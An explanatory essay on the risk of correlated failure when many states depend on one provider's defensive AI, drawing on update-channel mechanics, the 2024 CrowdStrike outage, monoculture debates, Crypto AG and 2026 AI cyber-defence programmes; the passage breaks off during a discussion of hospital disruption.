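# Correlated failure when many states rely on one provider's defensive AI

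## How defensive updates work and which states now share a provider

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence that finds and fixes software flaws, detects and stops attacks, or screens for biological threats. Security products have contained some form of AI for decades, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Generative AI is newer, and can look for vulnerabilities in source code and work through large amounts of network data quickly. Few states can build the strongest systems of this kind themselves, so most would have to get them from a provider, meaning the company or body that builds the system and sends out its updates.

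A state that relies on a provider's defensive AI also takes the provider's updates. If a dozen states use the same provider, one bad update can reach all of them within hours, and an attacker who breaks into the provider may not need to break into anyone else. The worry is that the provider becomes a shared point of catastrophic failure, so that states that would otherwise have had problems separately have them at the same time. The extent of this risk depends partly on what providers send and what it can do to a machine once it arrives.

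### Why security software updates so fast and sits so deep

Security products need more frequent updates than most software because they recognise hostile behaviour partly from descriptions of past attacks, and attackers change their methods to avoid matching those descriptions. A product that is three months out of date lacks descriptions of the attacks first seen in those months. Providers therefore send new detection material daily or even hourly, and customers who would test an ordinary update for weeks often install this kind immediately.

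CrowdStrike, the American security company whose faulty update crashed Windows machines around the world in July 2024, describes two kinds of update in a glossary to its review of that outage. Its Falcon product installs a program, called the sensor, on each customer's machine. "Sensor content", which includes the AI models that run on the machine, changes only when CrowdStrike releases a new version of the sensor. "Rapid response content", which consists of instructions for spotting particular behaviour, can change from the cloud at any time.

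Security products also tend to sit deeper in the machine than other software. An operating system has a core, the kernel, which controls memory, files and devices, and ordinary programs have to go through it for nearly everything. A product that must see every program start and every file open has a good view from inside the kernel. It can load early in start-up, before most malware, and an intruder with administrator rights finds it harder to switch off. The price is that a crash there takes the whole machine down, where a crash in an ordinary program only closes the program. Whoever controls code in the kernel also controls the machine. (Kernel access is common but not universal: Apple has moved security products on its Mac computers to an interface outside the kernel.)

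### One update, from the developer to the user's machine

The update channel is everything an update passes through between the provider's developers and the user's machine. An update might, for example, let a sensor program inspect a new kind of network traffic.

The developer saves the change to the provider's store of source code, usually after a colleague has reviewed it. A build system, a set of servers that turns source code into a runnable program, combines the change with many components that outsiders wrote and produces an installable file. Automated tests run on the file. In the next step, code signing, the provider's signing service computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to produce a signature that is valid only for that fingerprint. Distribution servers, which often belong to another company, copy the signed file around the world. The sensor on the user's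 machine periodically checks these servers for a new version. When it finds one, it downloads the file, verifies the signature with the provider's public key and installs the new version with all the privileges of the old one.

The signature check shows that somebody with the provider's key approved exactly this file and that nobody altered it on the way, but it does not show that the file is safe. The check will detect tampering on a distribution server. It will not detect tampering in the build system or a developer's mistake, because both happen before the provider signs the file.

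Rapid response content reaches machines in fewer steps, without anyone building a new program. At CrowdStrike, a cloud service creates the instructions, a component called the Content Validator checks them, and the service sends them out in "channel files". On the machine, one part of the sensor reads the channel file, and another observes, detects or blocks whatever the file describes. CrowdStrike gives the example of an instruction to spot malware that spreads through a network by misusing named pipes, which programs use to pass messages to each other. A channel file contains only data, not program code, but the code that reads it is already on the machine with its privileges in place, and a file that this code cannot handle may crash the machine.

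### Two routes to a common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared cause makes several systems fail at once. For example, if a hospital's two backup generators draw on the same fuel tank, bad fuel can stop both, so the second generator doesn't protect the hospital against a fuel problem.

A harmful update from a shared provider may be faulty or compromised. A faulty update does harm by mistake. Nobody chose its timing or its victims, the damage often shows quickly (machines crash, or legitimate traffic stops), and the provider has every reason to help with the repair. A compromised update is one that an attacker has altered or inserted and that arrives through the provider's own channel. The attacker may keep the update hidden for months, use it against only a few of the machines it reached, or save it for a crisis. Repair is also harder, because the normal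 remedy for a bad update is another update, and the victims can no longer trust the channel that would deliver it.

Mistakes are probably more common than attacks, because they don't require an enemy. But only an attacker can aim for a joint failure, in which all or nearly all the states in a scheme fail at the same time, and time it to coincide with another event, such as an invasion.

### Three forms in which states can receive defensive AI

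How much of this reaches a state depends on what the state takes from the provider. The lightest arrangement is to share outputs, where somebody uses the model to find a flaw and the state gets a patch or a warning. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026), the American company that makes the Claude models, launched a service that scans open-source projects for free with its strongest models. The service is part of a wider effort to find flaws in shared code and propose patches. Governments that use the code benefit even if they have no account with Anthropic. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar case with models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. CERT Polska, a Polish cyber incident response team, used them to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers checked the findings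 on real systems, and MikroTik released fixes.

Once a state has installed a patch like that, it needs nothing more from the AI provider for that flaw. It will want later patches, but those come through MikroTik's update channel, not OpenAI's, and the researchers and the manufacturer would both have to miss a mistake by the model before it could hurt anyone.

A hosted service ties a state much more closely to the provider. The model stays on the provider's computers, or on a cloud company's, and the state sends it work over a network, so the provider takes part in every request. The provider can replace the model, tighten the filters that block dangerous requests or close the account, and the user can't refuse a change by declining to install it. The terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which lets vetted security teams work with fewer blocks, illustrate how much control a provider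 can keep. Anthropic retains users' data to watch for misuse, with some exceptions, and reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. If it sees activity that violates its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". From 15 December 2026 it will also stop accepting long-lived API keys, the credentials with which programs log in, from users in the basic tier. This is a sensible precaution, but it also shows that a hosted service has a less visible update channel, through which one change can take effect for every user in a tier on the same date without the provider sending them a file.

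A state can also run the model itself. It receives the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and loads them onto its own machines. The provider then cannot switch the model off, and a bad update does harm only if the state installs it. The state still needs newer versions and information about new threats from the provider, and without them its defence quickly becomes outdated. Any flaw in the weights at delivery will be in every state's copy.

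Some hosted services superficially resemble this last form. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that vetted American public-sector teams could use its Mythos 5.2 model in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for US government work. This gives agencies some isolation from other customers, but the model still runs in Amazon's data centres, not their own.

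### Who shares a provider at the end of 2026

The main arrangements of 2026 are hosted services from two American companies. Anthropic's began on 7 April, when *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company held back from general release because it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The roughly 50 members included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 members in more than 15 countries, with power, water and healthcare better represented. By then, the first members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

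The new organisations are based in more than 15 countries, but that figure is not a count of governments that depend on Anthropic. Many of the new members are vendors whose code governments and others rely on, so Glasswing reaches most states indirectly, through patched software. It reaches many people this way, since Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million. Anthropic also said the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and many members already use the model to write patches. Finding more flaws leads to more updates, each of which has to be delivered through some organisation's update channel.

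In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier of its verification programme and started another programme for critical infrastructure. CrowdStrike, Hitachi and nine other firms joined the infrastructure programme, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026). A state that buys from two of these firms might believe it has a backup when both depend on the same model. Membership alone does not prove that they do, since a firm can use Claude to check its own code without building Claude into the products it sells.

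OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, says the company works with NATO's Communications and Information Agency to give the alliance's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Access for the core institutions does not extend to every member's national networks, but some members have their own access. Zorz lists the French cyber agency ANSSI and national agencies in Germany and Poland. Ukraine, which is outside NATO, uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure, after OpenAI made an offer in September.

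At least some of these users have kept other options open. In July a European Commission spokesman said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and was still seeking Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Later the EU's cyber agency ENISA and its incident response team CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws from the review and confirmed 95% of them as real, Zorz reports. NATO's agency has also mentioned evaluating competing products.

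The strongest defensive tools still come from few companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies deciding between them which defenders get these tools, and organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Both companies are also subject to the US government. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off its two newest models for all users after a White House directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The government later lifted its controls, but Axios noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. A state that uses one service from each company is better protected against a mistake at either one, but not against a US government decision that restricts both.

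For now, a technical failure at either company would probably do less harm than you might expect from these numbers, because the services mostly help people find and fix flaws. If Daybreak stopped working tomorrow, Polish routers would keep running, but the search for new flaws would slow down. The products that can disable a country's machines in a morning are still the older ones, which run a sensor in the kernel and receive fast updates. That could change, since Anthropic already lists automated detection and response among the uses of its models. All of these arrangements concern cyber defence, not biological threats.

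### Defensive AI as an inducement

So far the two companies have shared defensive AI with customers and friendly governments. States could also receive it in exchange for agreeing not to develop frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) themselves. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the reasoning behind such a bargain.

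Dennis and colleagues start from a collective action problem. All states may gain from common safety rules, but each may prefer to stay outside if the rules could hold back its own AI industry. Leading states could encourage others to join by sharing AI's benefits only with those that do, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" agenda promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. The same offer could slow an AI race. A state that is behind takes risks partly because it fears the consequences of losing. If the leaders credibly promise it money and useful technology even if it loses, it may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by taking risks to win. Defensive cyber tools suit this purpose because the giver also benefits when an attack that fails in one country does not spread to the next. Dennis and colleagues compare this with the satellite-tracking data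 that the United States shares with other governments, including China, to prevent collisions in orbit. They also mention AI that detects dangerous pathogens in public health data.

They give these as separate reasons for sharing, and combining them produces the bargain. They also describe the risks. In some models of AI competition, sharing particular technologies narrows the gap between leader and follower, which tempts the follower into a race it would otherwise have skipped. A leading state could also break its promise, and a sudden withdrawal could leave the recipients more vulnerable than before the deal.

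A tool that finds flaws for a defender also finds them for an attacker, so a provider that only half trusts a state will prefer to offer a hosted service, which it can monitor and cut off, rather than hand over the weights. The state then depends on the provider for every request. If the state has kept its side of the bargain, it also has no frontier model of its own. Its fallback, which GAO defines as a predefined alternative for when an AI system fails or becomes unavailable, would have to be another provider's service, if the terms allow one, or rule-based tools and people working by hand.

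## Three views of relying on one provider

A state that has given up building a frontier model in return for somebody else's defensive AI relies heavily on one provider. People disagree about how much this should worry it. Some hold that a failure at a shared provider endangers all its users at once. Others think most states would be safer with a strong shared provider than with weak defences of their own. A third, more practical view is that the number of providers matters less than how carefully each one releases its updates.

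Few of these people were writing about exactly this case. The classic texts, from 2003 to 2010, are about office computers running Windows, and the official advice issued after the CrowdStrike outage covers all kinds of software. Writers on states and AI mostly worry about who gets the strongest models and who can take them away, and pay less attention to updates. Only some of the older arguments apply well to states that share a defensive AI.

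### One flaw, many victims

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects them all. The word comes from farming, and the usual example is the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when a single blight destroyed a crop that was genetically the same everywhere. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case that computing has the same problem. Its seven authors, all security experts, wrote about Microsoft, whose Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

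They start from two ways an attack can threaten a whole society. It can hit a target that is unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or it can spread uncontrollably from machine to machine. A society can guard its unique targets because there are few of them and it is clear where to send people and money. It can't do the same for millions of ordinary machines whose owners are not security experts and shouldn't have to be. If nearly all of these machines run the same system, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) can spread through them using a single flaw. The Slammer worm used a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months.

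The argument's most useful point for states is about backups. Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy (having more of the same thing) from diversification (having different things). Redundancy works well against random faults but does very little against an attack that can reach every copy. A state that buys its spare capacity from its existing provider is therefore still exposed to that provider's mistakes.

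They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or a critical industry. They thought this cap would make the monoculture risk moot, which seems too strong. Half of a country's power companies could still fail on the same morning, and whether the country gets through the day would depend on how much the other half can carry. For an alliance, a similar cap would keep half the members defended while the others recovered. That is much better than all of them failing together, but I doubt the half that failed would consider the problem solved.

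The cap also does little if users can't switch providers. Geer and colleagues accused Microsoft of tying its programs together so tightly that customers could not replace one without replacing the rest. They wanted the company to publish its interfaces so that others could build substitutes, and opposed splitting it in two because that would replace one monopoly with two. A state could face a similar problem with defensive AI, since a contract with a second provider is little use if the state's logs, procedures and analysts work only with the first.

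(The industry association that published the 2003 report had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance for years, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer, for one, paid a price for them. He lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after co-writing the report, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).)

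In one respect a shared provider is worse than a shared operating system. A worm has to find its victims and get past their firewalls, whereas an update channel already has a list of the machines and permission to change them. This also makes the provider a more valuable target than any of its customers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a report for the US Air Force that otherwise favours uniform systems, gives the clearest version of this argument when it discusses the software that lets many separate servers run on one physical machine. Whoever breaks that software controls all of the servers, which makes it "a high-payoff compromise". The same holds for a provider with twenty governments as customers. An attacker might spend years on it, or bribe an employee, when no single one of the twenty would be worth the trouble. The provider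 can also spend more on its own protection, so the argument rests on the suspicion that the value of a successful attack grows faster than the provider's defences.

In an even worse case, the provider itself works for the other side, as Crypto AG did during the Cold War. Many governments that could not make good cipher machines bought them from this company in neutral Switzerland. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly and jointly bought the company. They had it sell machines whose codes they could break, and over the years its customers included more than 120 countries. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in 2020.

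The customers' security failed together for decades, and most never noticed because the machines went on encrypting messages as usual. The Soviet Union and China had never bought from Crypto AG, so they were safe from this operation. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI already knows which country's laws these companies must obey, and the greater risk is probably that this country's government could pressure them openly, rather than own them secretly.

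Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, base their case for Europe on this kind of pressure. They argue from dependence and don't rely on the idea of a monoculture. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or lethal targeting without human oversight, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI won a military contract within hours. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Washington may be able to make a provider relax or reinterpret its safety commitments, so European users need their own controls. The example only partly supports them, since Anthropic did refuse. Their other example, the June directive against Anthropic's two newest models, supports them better.

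They argue that Europe will have less room to act for itself in a crisis if it relies too heavily on American intelligence, cloud services and frontier models. They propose "asymmetric resilience", in which Europe invests in AI-driven defence, redundancy and the ability to recover quickly instead of trying to match American or Chinese offensive power. By the standard of the 2003 report, the redundancy would help only if the spare systems came from a different provider.

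Other states have fewer options than the EU. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity. It recommends that middle powers, the states with some influence but no frontier AI, work together. They already share information about AI risks through a loose network that includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. They could add cross-border response teams, bargain with AI companies as a bloc, and keep diplomatic backchannels open in places like Switzerland or Singapore. None of these measures would replace a failed provider, but they would give its customers someone to contact for help.

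### Why a strong common defence might still be safer

The best reply to this is that shared flaws are only one way attackers get in. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that the conventional view of monocultures is oversimplified and misleading. Two years earlier, they had run a workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to install nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers and wanted to know whether this was foolish. In the report, which Schneider submitted in 2008, they concluded that the answer depends on the kind of attack.

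Some attacks exploit badly configured machines. The participants believed that these configuration attacks were the most common because they were the easiest. A monoculture helps a great deal against them, since experts can take the time to secure one approved configuration. In a varied network, every machine has its own settings, and the chance that all of them are right is very small.

Technology attacks exploit mistakes in the software itself, and on these the workshop agreed with Geer and colleagues that a monoculture makes things worse. It recommended artificial diversity as a defence. A tool randomly changes details such as where each copy of a program keeps its data in memory, so that all the copies do the same job but an attack written for one will usually fail on another. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system. (When Microsoft announced the feature in 2006, Geer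 told eWeek of a sense of "total vindication", so both sides could claim it as their own.)

The third kind, trust attacks, exploits the tendency of machines within a network to trust each other. An attacker who takes over one machine can use it to reach the rest, and variety makes this easier because it gives the attacker more ways to get in. I think this is the workshop's most uncomfortable finding for anyone who wants each ally to build its own defences. If allies with separately built defences trust each other's machines, an attacker can break into the weakest ally's machines and use them to reach the others.

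The workshop advised going ahead with the monoculture, adding artificial diversity as soon as possible and reducing the trust between machines. It expected that once the easy configuration attacks stopped working, attackers would turn to flaws in the software that everyone now shared, so the benefits of uniformity would come early and the risks later.

The point about configuration applies to a provider of defensive AI, but it rests on the participants' belief about what causes most break-ins. They had no data on this, and Schneider noted that the National Security Agency could probably check. Artificial diversity is less help. It hampers an intruder who has to guess how a program is laid out in memory, but a compromised update arrives with permission to run, and every copy installs it regardless of memory layout. Even against ordinary intruders, the method works only some of the time, and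 often by turning a takeover into a crash. Schneider's report treats this as a serious drawback for an air force, which needs its systems running during combat. It would be just as serious for a state if its defensive program crashed.

Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later listed three flaws in its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). (Schneier and Schneider are different people.) First, computers are less alike than potatoes, because they sit behind different firewalls and have different settings and patches. He notes that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is also expensive and takes expertise, and one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by people who know each less well. Third, a little diversity adds little protection: "In monoculture terms,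 two is little better than one." Potatoes in South America survive because there are hundreds of varieties, and nobody is going to run hundreds of operating systems.

Schneier still thought monocultures were dangerous, but he had come to think that looking after existing infrastructure mattered more than making it varied. His first point is less reassuring when machines share an update channel, because a provider designs its updates to work despite local differences like those that stopped the Storm worm from reaching most machines.

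For AI, the case for pooling also rests on timing. Attackers will eventually get strong models by stealing them, building them or waiting for free ones to catch up, and defenders who don't have them by then will struggle to protect themselves. In 2025, researchers writing for Lawfare coined the term "differential access" for a strategy of shaping who gets these models so that defenders gain more than attackers. Many of the organisations most in need of help, such as water companies and hospitals, lack both the money and the staff to run such tools themselves. The efficient way to reach them is through a supplier they already have. A firm that monitors the networks of several hundred customers can protect all of them with one model, and the maker of an operating system can fix flaws before they reach any user.

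This approach deliberately increases reliance on a few suppliers. Its supporters accept this because most of these customers would otherwise go without. Their main complaint is that the existing schemes don't go far enough. According to the *Lawfare* article, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for those who need it most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to take the lead in expanding them. For a foreign government, this could mean wider access but also a larger role for Washington in deciding who gets it.

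Chatham House concedes that states have some reason to seek protection from either the United States or China, perhaps in exchange for energy, public data or preferential treatment, because the next big advance in cyber capability is unlikely to come from anywhere else. It adds that doing so would not guarantee them access to the best models in a crisis.

The case for a pooled defence is strongest on ordinary days. A small state with a few dozen specialists has to compare a shared service that may one day fail badly with a defence of its own that fails a little every week. These smaller failures rarely make international news, but it would be a mistake to ignore them.

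### Careful releases, however many providers

One view is that how providers release updates matters more than how many providers there are. A bad update does great harm only if it reaches many machines before anyone notices. In a staged release, a provider sends an update to a small group first and widens the release only if no harm appears. If it finds the mistake on the first one per cent of machines, it hardly matters whether it serves three states or thirty. If ten providers each send every update to all their customers at once, each failure will be smaller than if a single provider did the same for everyone, but there will probably be more failures.

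Officials and companies responded to the CrowdStrike outage in more or less this way. In October 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Safe Software Deployment* (2024) with the FBI and Australia's cyber agency. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) introduced it with a reminder of what the outage had done. The guidance treats a release as a process that begins long before customers see anything. It recommends that teams consider how a release could fail before they write code, have the company's own staff use the new version first where possible, and have a way to stop the rollout in an emergency. It also recommends investigating near misses in the same way as real incidents, because they show where the process is weak before anybody gets hurt.

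CISA wants providers to make their releases better rather than slower, and to give customers some control over when they receive them. Some customers deliberately stay one or two versions behind so that others find the bugs first. CISA warns that this leaves them without important fixes, and attackers can study a new patch to work out which flaw it closes, then target everyone who hasn't installed it. CISA leaves each provider to judge how quickly to send out an urgent security fix, as opposed to a routine one. This is a large gap for defensive AI, because a provider could call much of what it sends urgent.

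CISA can only advise, but Microsoft can set conditions for security vendors because their Windows products have to run on its system. It met the vendors in September 2024 to work out what they could do together. By June 2025 it required the partners in its antivirus programme to release updates to successive groups of machines, monitor the results and test their incident response, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Microsoft also lists two other changes, moving security products out of the kernel and providing a tool to remotely repair machines that no longer start. Gradual release limits how many machines a faulty update reaches, moving products out of the kernel limits the damage to each machine, and remote repair shortens recovery.

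This approach appeals to policymakers because it is fast. Microsoft changed the rules for many vendors in less than a year, while Geer and colleagues' plan would have required a long fight with one of the richest companies in the world. A group of states could similarly write release rules into their contract with a provider, without first finding a second provider.

Still, the claim that release practice matters *more* than the number of providers goes beyond what these organisations have argued. CISA's guidance does not discuss how many providers a customer should have. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that participants at the 2024 meeting agreed that everyone benefits from having "choices in security products". The organisations focused on releases because that was what they could change. They also had their own interests.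 CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google all contributed to CISA's guidance, which no doubt made it more practical, but none of them would have wanted it to tell customers to buy less from large providers.

### What the disagreement turns on

The risk of relying on one provider depends largely on how well release controls work when they are most needed. If they catch nearly every harmful update early, the risk is modest and most states should probably choose the better protection that a shared provider offers. People who worry about monocultures can point to two situations in which the controls may not help. In an emergency, the provider will want to skip steps, perhaps with its customers' encouragement. And an attacker with access to the update channel can write an update that works normally until it has reached every customer.

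Defensive AI may also fail in ways that the older texts don't cover. They mostly discuss crashes and break-ins, which somebody eventually notices. A model could instead become worse at detecting one kind of attack while still doing everything else well. All its users would then share that weakness, and the small group that received the update first would see nothing to report. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that AI agents behave differently in different settings, so one that passes a security assessment today may be less safe next month in another setting. This makes testing less reliable. It might also slightly reduce the risk of joint failure, if two states using the same model don't always fail on the same day, but I wouldn't plan a defence around that possibility.

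How much a second provider helps also depends on whether it would fail independently of the first. Geer and colleagues assume that different products have different flaws, which is reasonable for operating systems that separate teams wrote from scratch. But AI companies may rent computers from the same cloud firms and train on much of the same data, and the two leading ones answer to the same government. A government that bought cipher machines from both Crypto AG and its Swiss rival Omnisec to be safe might have been no safer than if it had bought from only one. In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Omnisec, like Crypto AG, had sold manipulated equipment.

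Finally, the risk depends on how long a state can manage alone. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Geer argued that if a dependence creates a risk, one must either give up the dependence or mitigate the risk. A state that can get through a month with older tools and its own people has mitigated much of the risk, and even a joint failure may be only an expensive nuisance to it. A state that can last only two days is still exposed, however good its provider usually is. A good provider also gives a state less reason to keep its own people in practice. Within each state, hospitals, towns and small utilities are likely to struggle first, since they often have the fewest technical staff and the fewest alternatives.

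## Faulty updates: the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

Three recent outages show how widely the effects of one provider's mistake can spread. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines. Cloudflare is an American company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. On 18 November 2025 it cut off many of the sites it protects, and on 5 December it did so again. None of these outages was caused by an attack. Both companies published long accounts that trace each mistake from its origin to the machines that stopped. They have an incentive to play down their mistakes, but outsiders have checked parts of these accounts. Microsoft examined the CrowdStrike crashes, and the monitoring firm ThousandEyes measured the November outage from outside Cloudflare.

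### Twenty inputs for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike introduced the flaw behind its outage almost five months before anyone noticed it. On 28 February 2024, the company released version 7.11 of its sensor, with a new template for spotting attacks that misuse named pipes. A template defines a set of numbered fields, which the sensor fills with facts about an event on the machine. CrowdStrike later sends instructions from the cloud that specify what the fields must contain for the event to look suspicious. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code filled in only 20.

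The tests missed the mismatch because all the test data, which CrowdStrike's staff had chosen by hand, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software didn't need to read the field, and the missing value caused no error. Twelve automated test cases passed, and so did a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike released its first real instruction for the template that day and three more in April, and all of them worked. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives these successes as one reason the company trusted the next batch. They were weak evidence, because none of the four instructions made the software read the 21st field.

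At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more instructions. According to its *Technical Details* (2024), the update was meant to detect attackers who had recently started using certain named pipes to control machines they had broken into. One of the two instructions required a particular value in the 21st field. The Content Validator had compared the file with the template's definition, which specified 21 inputs, and passed it.

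The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20. Each item was the memory address of a piece of text to compare. Where a 21st address would have been, there was an unrelated number. The code checked whether this number was zero, the usual sign of a missing address. It wasn't, so the sensor treated it as an address and tried to read from a place where there was nothing to read. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. Because the sensor was running in the kernel, Windows halted the whole machine, and many machines crashed again when they restarted. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) reached the same diagnosis from crash reports that customers chose to send.

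This would have been easy to prevent. One test with a real value in the last field would have exposed the mismatch, and a line of code comparing the number of inputs with the number of fields would have too. CrowdStrike added that check to the sensor's code on 25 July, six days after the outage.

### The AI models were not at fault

Errors in the rule content, which people had written, and in the code that read it caused the CrowdStrike crash. CrowdStrike describes this content as separate from the machine-learning models on the sensor, which played no part in the crash. The outage was therefore not a failure of defensive AI, although CrowdStrike advertises Falcon as an AI product.

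CrowdStrike releases each new version of the sensor, including its models, first to its own staff, then to customers who have volunteered to receive it early, and then to everyone else. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. In July 2024 the rapid response content went through none of these stages. Customers who had stayed two versions behind still received the faulty file within the hour, as long as their version was 7.11 or later.

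Outside certification did not prevent the crash either. Microsoft's testing laboratory had evaluated and signed CrowdStrike's driver, as SecurityWeek noted, but the crash came from content loaded from outside the driver. Certification runs the sensor with the content files current at the time, so it could not have tested the driver against a file written five months later.

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, defended the speed of these updates before Congress in September 2024. In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), he said the company was built on the principle of acting faster than the attacker. He also compared the product to community immunity, because CrowdStrike learns from an attack on one customer how to protect all the others. The comparison fairly describes why a shared provider is useful, but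 CrowdStrike distributes that protection through the same files that spread the crash.

### How many machines, and what it cost

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then it had crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Microsoft attributed the large effects to CrowdStrike's use by organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals called off operations, and some American emergency call systems stopped working properly.

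A machine was unaffected if it ran Linux or macOS, if its sensor was older than version 7.11, or if it was switched off or offline for those 78 minutes. The hour must have affected how many machines were hit in each country, since it was early afternoon in Sydney, where people were at work, but just after midnight in New York, where many office computers would have been off. Servers run all night, so the hour can only have protected some of the machines in any country.

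The outage hit dozens of countries at once, but it wasn't a joint failure of states, because most machines in every country kept running. This was partly because organisations had bought different products. CrowdStrike, the market leader in protecting individual machines, had a share of only 17.7% in 2023. The closest parallel to a group of governments sharing one provider is inside the United States, where Meyers listed 43 of the 50 states as customers. We can't infer from that figure how many of them went down, because a state government may run Falcon on all of its machines or only a few.

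The most widely quoted estimate of the cost, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). It covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and excludes Microsoft. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, concluded that the outage had disrupted 124 of the remaining 499 companies and used its own financial model to estimate their direct losses by sector. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that these direct losses are lost revenue and extra expenses. Healthcare lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and airlines at $0.86 billion.

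The estimate leaves out everyone outside the Fortune 500, including smaller companies and governments, as well as the losses of businesses that depended on a company that was down. The true total was probably much higher. However, the figure comes from a model that Parametrix ran within a week of the outage, and the company's report gives the results without the equations. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) relayed an average loss of $44 million per Fortune 500 company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. That average holds only for the 124 companies that the outage hit. The average across all 499 is about $11 million.

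Insurers expected to pay only a small part of these losses, so customers had to bear most of the cost of the provider's mistake. Parametrix put the insured share at 10% to 20%, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Fortune (2024) reported similar ranges from the broker Guy Carpenter ($300 million to $1 billion) and the analytics firm CyberCube ($400 million to $1.5 billion).

Parametrix also found some evidence that diversity limits the damage from an outage. It monitors about 6,000 software and IT companies, of which around 300 report some interruption on a normal working day. On 19 July the number rose to 700, compared with more than 1,000 in some earlier outages. Parametrix attributes the lower number to these companies mostly running their cloud servers on Linux. If they had used Windows, the outage would also have reached the many businesses that rely on them.

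### What happened in hospitals

Money is a poor measure of what a state would lose if its defences crashed its hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) provides the best figures on hospital disruption from the outage. The researchers were already scanning American hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, so they had measurements from two weeks before the outage to two weeks after it.

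Every three hours, the study's researchers scanned the internet addresses of hospitals that keep patient records in Epic's software and counted how many responded. They recorded a disruption when a hospital's count fell at least two standard deviations below its normal level. Every two and a half hours, they also tested the connection points through which other programs fetch patient records. An average of six of these failed per day before the outage, 128 failed on 19 July, and an average of 10.5 failed per day afterwards.

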